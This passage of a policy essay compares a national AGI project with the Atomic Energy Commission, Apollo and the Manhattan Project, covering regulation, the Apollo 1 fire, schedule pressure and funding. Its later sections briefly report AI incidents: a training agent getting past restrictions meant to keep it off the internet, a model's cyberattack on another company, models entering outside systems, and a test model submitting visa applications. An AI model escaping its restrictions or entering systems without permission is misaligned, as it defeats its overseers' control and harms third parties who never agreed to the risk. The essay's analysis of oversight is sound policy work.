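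A licence alone did not persuade many companies to invest. Accidents at research reactors made them fear enormous damages claims, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability and arranged compensation for victims. The first large, privately financed nuclear plant opened in Illinois in 1960.

The commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the 1960s critics were accusing it of lax rules on radiation and reactor safety. In 1974 Congress split it into a safety regulator and a research agency. The research agency's work, including nuclear weapons, passed to the Energy Department in 1977. That year Congress also abolished the Joint Committee, which had become a strong supporter of the industry it was supposed to oversee.

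The 1954 Act is a closer precedent for AI than the 1946 one because it let private firms own dangerous technology under conditions set by the government. But the government owned all the fissile material in 1954 and could refuse to lend it to companies that broke the rules. AI companies already have the model weights, so a regulator would have to rely on inspections and penalties.

### Is Apollo a better model?

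Chessen and Martell base much of their case for an Apollo-style AGI programme on public trust. They think nuclear power lost that trust partly because people associated it with secret weapons, even though by their count it had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Apollo, by contrast, was open enough to inspire and train people. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 on a scholarship connected with it.

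They also reject the idea that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" that wins a conflict simply by existing. They expect it to be more like a general-purpose technology, so the country that spreads it best through schools, hospitals and businesses will benefit most. To help small firms adopt AI, they suggest offices like those that taught new methods to American farmers. They doubt that the United States would win a race to build data centres and power stations, because China is very good at large construction projects.

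Apollo does support part of this case, because an open civilian programme can be offered to a rival as a joint project, which would have been unthinkable for the bomb. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. The joint landing never happened, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on one without congressional consent, but the two countries linked spacecraft in orbit in 1975.

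However, Apollo had much closer ties to the military than Chessen and Martell suggest. In a private meeting in 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head that he was "not that interested in space" and that the landing mattered because of the race with the Soviet Union. Modified Army and Air Force missiles carried the first American astronauts. The Saturn V was not a weapon, but the team that designed it, led by Wernher von Braun, had come to NASA from the Army. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, ran the Minuteman missile programme before directing Apollo from 1964 to 1969. Two of the three Apollo 11 astronauts were serving Air Force officers.

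Apollo was a civilian programme because NASA set the requirements and published the results. NASA could be this open partly because the law that created it left military space work to the Pentagon, which ran secret spy satellites at the same time. A lunar lander and a spy satellite were separate machines, but the same AI model can do both civilian and military work, so a public AI programme would have military uses from the beginning.

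The trust argument is also weaker than it looks. Civilians ran American nuclear power throughout the period when it lost the public's confidence. Fear of weapons and radiation probably caused much of that loss, as Chessen and Martell say, but a civilian agency contributed by promoting reactors while judging their safety. A civilian-led AGI programme could repeat that mistake.

A peaceful name also might not reassure China. Chessen and Martell want the programme to preserve American leadership and help the United States win a competition with China, and Chinese officials can read that too. Apollo was a public, civilian programme, and the Soviet Union still responded with a secret lunar programme.

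### The Super Intelligence Force

Congress decided in 1946 which civilians should take over nuclear technology from the Army. In 2026 the government is instead deciding which of its agencies should supervise the private companies that control AI.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists as members the vice president, the defense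 and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks.

All four leaders are civilians, but two work for intelligence or military agencies that are major users of AI. Michael is to build the system developers will use to report breaches and hacks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director will run a group on September's voluntary accord.

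Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It was also dealing with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

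In December the accord's six signatories accepted some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

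### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most important dispute over military AI so far was between a private company and a civilian defense secretary, not between soldiers and civilians.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either forbidden use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

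Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

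Each side had a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army can't let its suppliers decide which lawful missions it may carry out. But a company should normally be free to turn down a contract, and if the government punishes it for refusing, other companies will find it harder to object even when they find a real danger.

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the systems must be robust, steerable and controllable. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, which makes that kind of refusal harder. The rule is easy to defend when a system is in the middle of an operation, since a sudden shutdown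 could get people killed. But it would be dangerous if a developer found a model behaving unpredictably and could not get approval in time to disable it.

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

LawAI calls the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June a de facto licensing system, and argues that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for independent audits and for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

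*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
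| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on how fast AI improves | Yes | No | No |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping a model to itself. The regulator could also limit how quickly capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would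 be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of this would take effect only after 18 months.

Deciding which models the law covers is also difficult. The July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The abandoned export rule on model weights used the same threshold, and FRONTIER would have left the same gap.

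According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill would have used the same threshold but given the testing to the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission, and its laboratories employ many scientists used to secret work, but it also designs nuclear weapons.

### Does the civilian label matter?

Commerce is a civilian department, but it would have a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Its job is to help American business, and AI is one of the country's most valuable industries. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have a different conflict. They need the best models for their own work, so they may be reluctant to declare a model too dangerous to use or to report its faults to the public.

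A regulator would also need enough independence to say no. An earlier version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary appoint the regulator's head without a Senate vote, as *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Atomic energy commissioners needed the Senate's approval and had fixed terms. Truman still overruled them on the hydrogen bomb, but they could give him unwelcome advice without expecting to be fired immediately.

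Whether an agency is civilian or military still matters in some situations. Military secrecy rules can keep outside scientists from working on a problem, and officers have to obey lawful orders even when they disagree. Civilian staff can usually resign, and a civilian agency can publish more. These are good reasons to keep general oversight of AI out of the Pentagon, though the armed forces would still have to test the systems they use in combat.

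The right to inspect probably matters most for AI, because companies know far more about their models than the government does. A civilian regulator that sees only what developers choose to report would know less than a military one with its own testers inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act would give a civilian agency that access, but the agency would have to hire people who could earn much more at the companies they inspected. It would also need help from the NSA to judge whether a model could break into military networks, and the two agencies might disagree about whether to release the model. Under the 1946 Act, the president settled such disputes, and Congress had a committee with the staff and clearances to question the decisions.

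## What did Apollo's deadline do to safety?

Apollo had civilian managers whom Congress could question, but a fire still killed its first crew of three on 27 January 1967, during a launch-pad test that NASA had not classed as hazardous. The deadline made problems harder to find and fix, though it probably didn't create the main danger, which almost nobody had recognised. NASA later took other large risks to land on the Moon by the end of 1969, and it succeeded.

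### The fire of 27 January 1967

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) describes an accident during a countdown rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight, planned for February 1967. Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in the command module, the crew's cabin, on top of an unfuelled rocket.

Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the 14.7 of the air outside. Ordinary air is only about 21% oxygen, so the cabin contained much more of it than the same volume of air:

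16.7 ÷ (0.21 × 14.7) ≈ 5.4 times as much

In space, the cabin would have held pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch, about 1.6 times the oxygen pressure in air at sea level. A fire in flight would therefore have been much less fierce than one in the ground test.

The cabin also contained a lot of flammable material, some of it there only for the test. An electrical arc probably started the fire near the floor on the left side, where power wiring ran, though investigators never proved exactly where it began. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* criticised the design, installation and inspection of the wiring.

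The crew could not get out because the inner hatch opened inwards and pressure in the cabin held it shut. On a hatch of 1,000 square inches, for example, the extra 2 pounds per square inch at the start of the test would have pushed outwards with a force of 2,000 pounds. The fire then heated the gas and raised the pressure further. Even in normal conditions, opening the hatches took at least 90 seconds.

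| Time after the crew reported a fire | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15 seconds | The pressure burst the cabin |
| About 25 seconds | The fire had used up the cabin's oxygen |
| 4 minutes 55 seconds | Workers got the hatches off |
| 8 minutes 55 seconds | The first firefighters arrived |
| At least 11 minutes 55 seconds | The first doctor arrived |

Toxic gases killed the astronauts, and doctors concluded that nobody could have revived them by the time the hatches were off. According to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, help was so far away because the site's usual emergency procedures applied only to hazardous tests, and NASA had not classified this test as hazardous.

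### The Phillips review and other warnings

NASA already knew that North American Aviation, which built the command module, was in trouble. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, led a review of the company's work on the module and on the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. In a letter accompanying the findings, he told the company's president that he could find no real basis for confidence in the company's future performance (Phillips, 1965, *Phillips Report*).

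The reviewers found that the estimated cost of ten rocket stages had more than tripled. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year late. The factory shipped equipment with thousands of hours of work still to do, and NASA's inspectors kept finding defects that the company's own inspectors had missed. Managers were so busy with each day's crisis that they neglected later work.

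Phillips wanted to get the programme back on schedule, and the review's main findings concerned delay, cost and workmanship, not fire. NASA officials later testified that the problems the review found had not caused the accident. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during the review. Some of the board's criticisms also resembled those Phillips had made. The company had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered 623 more afterwards.

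NASA also had warnings about oxygen. Serious oxygen fires had happened elsewhere, and by 1964 the agency had commissioned research on the danger. But its engineers believed they had removed every source of ignition, so they saw less need for a fire extinguisher or a quick-opening hatch. They also left both out for safety reasons, since an extinguisher could give off toxic fumes and a quick-opening hatch might open by accident in space. Grissom's first spacecraft had sunk in 1961 after its hatch blew open too early.

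### Did schedule pressure cause the fire?

The Senate committee blamed complacency. Astronauts had used pure oxygen safely in the earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes, and hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, failed to see that this test was dangerous. Staff received 209 pages of revised instructions the evening before the test, a clear sign of haste, but the board found that the changes did not contribute to the accident. If complacency was the whole cause, another six months would not have helped, because NASA would have run the same test in the same atmosphere.

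The best evidence that the schedule mattered comes from James Webb, NASA's head. In November 1967 he told the committee that the redesigned cabin drew partly on knowledge NASA had at the time of the fire but could not have used "without major change in the whole schedule". He cited the removal of flammable material as one improvement, but did not make clear how much of it NASA could have done earlier. Rushed work can also leave more faults in the wiring, and a single arc could start a fire.

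After the accident, investigators set fire to a full-scale copy of the cabin and closely reproduced what had happened. NASA could have run this test in 1966, in far less time than the later redesign took, but nobody thought it necessary. Complacency therefore looks like the main cause. The tight schedule made it harder to correct, because managers under pressure to finish the planned tests had little reason to look for new ones.

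### The redesign

NASA severely restricted flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. It also added a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, a way to fight fires and an emergency oxygen supply. On the launch pad, engineers eventually replaced the pure oxygen with a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. They kept low-pressure pure oxygen in space because a mixture of gases had its own risks, such as giving the crew the bends if the pressure fell suddenly.

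NASA also put George Low in charge of the spacecraft programme, and North American replaced the head of its space division. NASA set up a flight safety office that was independent of the managers running the flights, and Congress required a separate panel to advise on hazards.

The next Apollo crew flew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. NASA estimated in May 1967 that the accident added about $472 million, or 2%, to the programme's cost. The delay mattered less than it might have because other parts were late too. The Saturn V did not fly until November 1967, and the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, did not fly until January 1968.

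The Senate committee approved of the delay but still defended Kennedy's target date, because it thought the programme would take more and more time and money without it. Brooke and Percy wanted a more flexible goal, "more incentive than directive", and wrote that landing after 1969 would not be a disaster.

### Risks that paid off

To save time, NASA had already changed how it tested rockets. The engineers building the Saturn V expected to fly the first stage alone, then the first two stages, then all three. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, decided to fly all three from the start, an approach NASA called all-up testing.

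A simple calculation shows why this could save so much time. Suppose each stage has an 80% chance of working on any flight, and engineers repeat each test until it succeeds. Adding one stage at a time takes on average:

1/0.8 + 1/0.8² + 1/0.8³ ≈ 4.8 flights

Testing all three together takes about 2.0 flights (1/0.8³). The calculation leaves out what engineers learn from each failure, and a first-stage failure in an all-up test also destroys two expensive upper stages. But with no crew on board, NASA risked money and time, not lives. The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967.

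Apollo 8 was a different kind of gamble. On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two engines stopped early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA had planned another uncrewed flight, but after engineers tested their fixes on the ground, it put three astronauts on the next Saturn V. The lunar module was not ready, so in December NASA sent the crew round the Moon without one. Its managers also worried that the Soviet Union would send people round the Moon first.

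| Saturn V flight | NASA's plan in November 1967 | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Uncrewed test | Uncrewed test, with several failures |
| Third | Uncrewed test | Apollo 8, with a crew round the Moon |
| Fourth | First crew, with a lunar module | Apollo 9, with a crew and lunar module in Earth orbit |
| Fifth | Practice for a landing | Apollo 10, a rehearsal near the Moon |
| Sixth | Practice for a landing | Apollo 11, the first landing |
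| Ninth | Earliest possible landing | Apollo 14, the third landing |

Apollo 8's crew depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion would have killed its crew.

Skipping test flights probably allowed NASA to meet the deadline, with about five months to spare, but one success doesn't show that the odds were good. Apollo 8 was still a more defensible risk than the 1967 ground test, because NASA's managers knew what could go wrong and had time to prepare for it.

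### Who sets the pace in AI?

No president has set a date for AGI. AI developers hurry because a rival may release a better model first, and because investors have invested enormous sums and expect growth. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026.

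The American government has not tried to reduce this pressure. President Trump said that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI still stopped some of its most advanced work twice in three months. The first pause followed a cyberattack by one of its models on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced on 25 September that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The wider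 pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). NASA had similarly believed that it had removed every source of ignition. But OpenAI had also prepared for its assumption to be wrong, and its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. NASA had no comparable backup when the cabin caught fire.

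Complacency explains less about AI than about Apollo 1. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many staff no longer thought their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Anonymous interviews can't show how common these views are, but they do show that some of the people doing the work see a danger. Their situation is closer to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in cold weather.

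The companies told Mills they were willing to slow down. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Competition evidently doesn't rule out pauses, although these were far shorter than NASA's. OpenAI's wider pause in September lasted about six days. That may have been enough, since closing a gap in a computer network takes much less work than rebuilding a spacecraft. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer without rivals.

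### Why NASA could learn more easily

Everyone at the launch site knew within minutes that something had gone terribly wrong, but AI incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models entered outside systems during security tests in 2026, and two of the affected companies found out only when Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. If a developer isn't watching closely or prefers not to tell anyone, there may be no investigation.

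The astronauts had accepted the danger of spaceflight, though nobody had told them that this test was especially hazardous, but the owners of the systems that AI agents entered had not agreed to any risk. NASA could also promise that no crew would fly until the astronauts were satisfied with the new spacecraft. AI developers can't rely on the consent of a small group of volunteers, because a serious failure could harm people anywhere.

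Investigators never found the exact spark, but they could explain the fire well enough to prevent another. AI developers have an easier job in one way, because they can keep a full record of what an agent did and run the same model again. But the record may not explain why the agent did it, and a fix that works on one model may not work on a more capable one. OpenAI treats "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence, as a long-term aim. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

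NASA could also halt every American flight to the Moon, whereas OpenAI could stop only its own work. NASA could not stop the Soviet program, but by luck that program paused around the same time. The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft crashed in April 1967, and the Soviet Union did not launch another crew for 18 months.

### What would a national project with a deadline do?

A single national AI project could stop all its work at once, as NASA did. Some bills before Congress would give the government similar power over private developers. Stopping everyone at once would remove the fear of losing ground to an American competitor, but not to China. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which is much less than agreeing to stop together.

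A project could also keep better records of incidents and share them among all its teams, but that would not necessarily give the public a clearer view of the incidents. Most members of the board that investigated the fire worked for NASA, and *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, describes reporters' fears that the full story would never come out. The board still harshly criticized both NASA and its contractor, and the Senate held public hearings. A secret AI project might not allow such criticism or public hearings.

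Even Apollo's managers withheld bad news. In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA officials about the Phillips review, and they told him they knew of no unusual report. Congress first got a copy from an unofficial source. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the report had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed.

Brooke and Percy suggested fixed rules to prevent this. For example, NASA would have to tell Congress whenever a major contract was heading for a 15% cost overrun or a contractor's failings called for a special review. An AI project could have similar rules for serious incidents, so that managers could not decide case by case whether to report them.

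A government deadline could undo much of the benefit of removing domestic competition. Kennedy set his in 1961, more than eight years ahead, which gave NASA enough slack to lose 20 months and still meet the deadline. A president who promised AGI within one term would leave far less slack, and nobody can estimate AGI's timeline as well as engineers could estimate Apollo's. When a project falls behind, managers tend to cut tests. Phillips found that the Saturn V's second stage was still late in 1965 even after NASA and its contractor had dropped some of the planned testing.

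Deadlines would do less harm if they applied only to work that engineers can schedule, such as building data centres or installing monitoring. Training could then continue only when the evidence of safety was good enough. OpenAI similarly proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Someone other than the project's managers would have to judge that evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial in which four outside organisations examine the company's safeguards from inside. A national project could give assessors like these the power to stop a training run, and announce in advance that the president's target date would move if they used it.

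## What happened to NASA once the goal was reached?

NASA met Kennedy's deadline, but its budget had been falling for years by then. Its share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had nearly halved by the first Moon landing. President Nixon then rejected a plan to go to Mars, and NASA cancelled its last planned Moon missions and turned to a space shuttle with no comparable goal. Commercial AI doesn't depend on a single political goal, though investors can withdraw money too. A government AGI project built to beat a rival would be more vulnerable to cuts like NASA's.

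### A budget that peaked before the landing

| Fiscal year | Money from Congress, billions of 2025 dollars | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 27.1 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 52.8 | 2.29% |
| 1964 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 69.8 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 59.4 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 52.0 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
| 1970 | 37.6 | 1.92% |
| 1972 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
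| 1975 | 23.0 | 0.98% |

The two columns peak in different years because Congress provides money before NASA spends it. The 1969 fiscal year ended on 30 June, three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. By then Congress had cut NASA's annual budget, adjusted for inflation, by 39% from its 1964 peak.

Some decline in NASA's budget was inevitable, since it had already built its launch sites and designed its rockets. But Logsdon (2014) points out in *Lessons from the Past* that President Johnson refused to approve any of NASA's proposals for what should follow Apollo, so NASA had no large new project to start as Apollo wound down. Johnson cut NASA's share of the federal budget by a larger percentage than any later president, mostly by putting off a decision about what came next.

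At its peak, NASA had more than 34,000 employees, and its contractors had about 375,000 people working on its programmes. By 1970, the combined workforce had fallen by more than half. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, NASA and its contractors laid off thousands of people in a series of smaller cuts, according to *Moonport*.

### No to Mars, yes to the shuttle

On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA presented a plan for Mars to a committee that Nixon had set up. Under the plan, the first crew would leave Earth on 12 November 1981 and reach Mars the following August. The committee recommended preparing for a Mars mission in the 1980s, but Nixon rejected the recommendation within months.

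By December 1969, after two landings, Nixon was losing interest in the Moon and telling colleagues that he saw no need to go six more times. NASA stopped producing the Saturn V rocket, and on 2 September 1970 its head, Thomas Paine, announced the cancellation of two missions, then numbered Apollo 15 and Apollo 19 (AmericaSpace's *‘A Nation of Quitters’* (2015)). NASA renumbered the rest, so the last became Apollo 17. Logsdon's *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014) describes how Nixon, frightened by the Apollo 13 accident, tried in 1971 to cancel the final two missions as well, until his advisers talked him out of it. The unused Saturn Vs went to museums.

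In March 1970 Nixon said that space would become "a normal and regular part of our national life". In practice, NASA lost its special priority and had to compete with every other agency for money.

Nixon approved the space shuttle in January 1972. NASA manager George Low had successfully argued that a shuttle would keep astronauts flying without committing the country to a major new goal. Aerospace jobs in California, a state Nixon wanted to win that November, also helped. But a panel of scientific advisers had warned in October 1971 that such a large and risky programme would probably need a long-term national commitment like Apollo's, and that no such commitment was apparent. Logsdon blames much of NASA's later drift on the decision to build a vehicle before deciding what it was for.

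### Beating the Soviet Union was the point

Public opinion alone probably doesn't explain the cuts. Nixon told Paine in January 1970 that, according to polls, the public favored cutting space spending. But the historian Roger Launius found that throughout the 1960s most Americans had already doubted that Apollo was worth its cost, except in a poll around the time of the first landing.

However, most of the public had also opposed the expense in May 1961, and Kennedy went ahead anyway. Public enthusiasm had never been very strong, but by 1970 the president no longer had a foreign policy reason to overrule the public. The Congressional Research Service stresses that both Apollo and the Manhattan Project won support as responses to a perceived threat. Once Americans had reached the Moon first, another landing did little to answer that threat.

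The landing can't explain the cuts that came before it. *Moonport* suggests that the biggest cause was probably better relations with the Soviet Union, and also mentions the Vietnam War, inflation and unrest in American cities. Johnson's choices fit this account, since he kept paying for the race to the Moon but not for NASA's plans for afterwards.

Logsdon thinks Nixon's decision may have fairly reflected what the public wanted. The trouble was that NASA and its supporters kept their ambitions while the money shrank. NASA still had research centres, staff and contractors that needed work, and the shuttle provided some.

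### The atomic slump of 1945 to 1947

When Japan surrendered, the Manhattan Project had met its goal, and it went through a shorter version of the same decline. In September 1945 the Army closed the S-50 thermal diffusion plant and the less efficient part of Y-12. Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in October, and many other scientists went back to universities. In March 1946 operators shut down one of Hanford's three reactors because radiation was making its graphite swell and they wanted to keep the reactor in reserve.

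Congress took until August 1946 to decide who would run the programme, which gave people another reason to leave. The Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and that April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had very few bombs and that none was assembled. Each bomb needed a skilled team to assemble it, and most of the wartime teams had left.

The nuclear weapons program's postwar slump ended because the Soviet Union replaced Germany and Japan as the reason for building bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission began expanding Hanford in 1947. NASA had no similar recovery because no new rival appeared in space after 1969.

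### What could cut off private money for AI?

AI companies get money from customers, a source NASA never had. One Moon landing could satisfy a president, but a business that gets useful work from a model this month will usually want more next month. A model that everybody agreed was AGI would probably increase demand, and the end of a race with China would not by itself make customers cancel their subscriptions.

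But AI developers also spend money they expect to earn later, so they depend on investors. In the autumn of 2026 those investors became nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. By 5 November CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half their value (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). An index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11.2% that day.

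Higher interest rates had made borrowing harder, and investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the new American capacity expected in 2028. So politics can reduce spending on AI even when Congress provides none of the money.

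Share prices fell sharply again on 4 December. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, after customers responded coolly to its latest model (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Flat sales are better evidence of a funding risk than share prices are, because they leave less money for research. Some of the day's fall had other causes, such as Nvidia's failure to file its accounts on time.

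Investors were becoming choosier but had not abandoned AI. *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported that by October Anthropic was the only company left on what had been a busy autumn schedule of technology share offerings. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 4 December its shares rose more than 4% to a new high, while chip shares fell 6.4% (每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026)). OpenAI had reportedly cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion (吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*).

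### Anthropic's bills to 2045

Congress could cut NASA's budget every year. Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its own, because it has signed contracts for computing power that run as far ahead as 2045. The total had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the average up to 2030 is:

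($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

Anthropic's sales of $68 billion a year would have to grow by more than 70% to cover these bills, before the company paid its staff. That is not a demanding target for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, but growth can stop suddenly, as OpenAI's did in the autumn. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to fall back on at the end of September, before its share sale (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

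Anthropic may never have to pay some of the commitments. In an earlier version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the total came with a right to cancel or would take effect only if certain conditions were met, such as a partner raising money or finishing a building. But most of the large deals Anthropic had disclosed by September could not be cancelled, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

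If demand fell, Anthropic might keep spending for a while and then face a sudden crisis, whereas NASA shrank over a decade. Data centre owners and their lenders would share the losses. The buildings and newer chips would still be useful, so other companies could rent them cheaply, as they did with fibre-optic cables after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. A government that relied on Anthropic's models might also feel it had to rescue the company.

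### Who would look after a finished AGI project?

A state AGI project could lose its political purpose if China fell behind or agreed with the United States to slow down. A president could also declare victory whenever it was convenient, since no agreed test for AGI exists. In any of these cases, Congress might ask why it was still paying, as it did with NASA.

The government would still face large costs if its rival disappeared. Berg and Ho's three-year project, funded at NASA's peak share of GDP, would leave the government with about $586 billion of computing hardware. If that hardware lasted six years, replacing it would cost nearly $100 billion a year, four times NASA's 2026 budget. Electricity for a site drawing 7.4 gigawatts all year, about 65 million megawatt-hours, would add $3.9 billion a year at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

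Congress could reasonably decide to stop paying most of these costs. It could let the hardware age, sell the data centres or rent them to companies. The model weights would be harder to dispose of safely. Unlike a Saturn V, which is harmless in a museum, an abandoned model would still be worth stealing. Guarding an offline copy would cost little compared with running a data centre, but it would require trustworthy staff for as long as the model remained dangerous.

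Keeping the model in use would be riskier. Hospitals, government offices or the armed forces might depend on it by then, and someone would have to fix new security flaws and watch for misuse. The people who understood the model best could leave for private companies as soon as the project's future looked doubtful, much as scientists left Los Alamos. A private company could take over the work and charge for it, but it would have little reason to maintain a model with only a few government users.

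Congress could reduce these problems by naming a successor agency and setting money aside before the project finished. American law already requires the owners of nuclear power stations to build up funds for dismantling them. An AGI project could build up a similar fund for guarding or deleting its weights and shutting down its sites, but the fund would have to be hard for a later Congress to spend on anything else.

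### When a programme outlives its purpose

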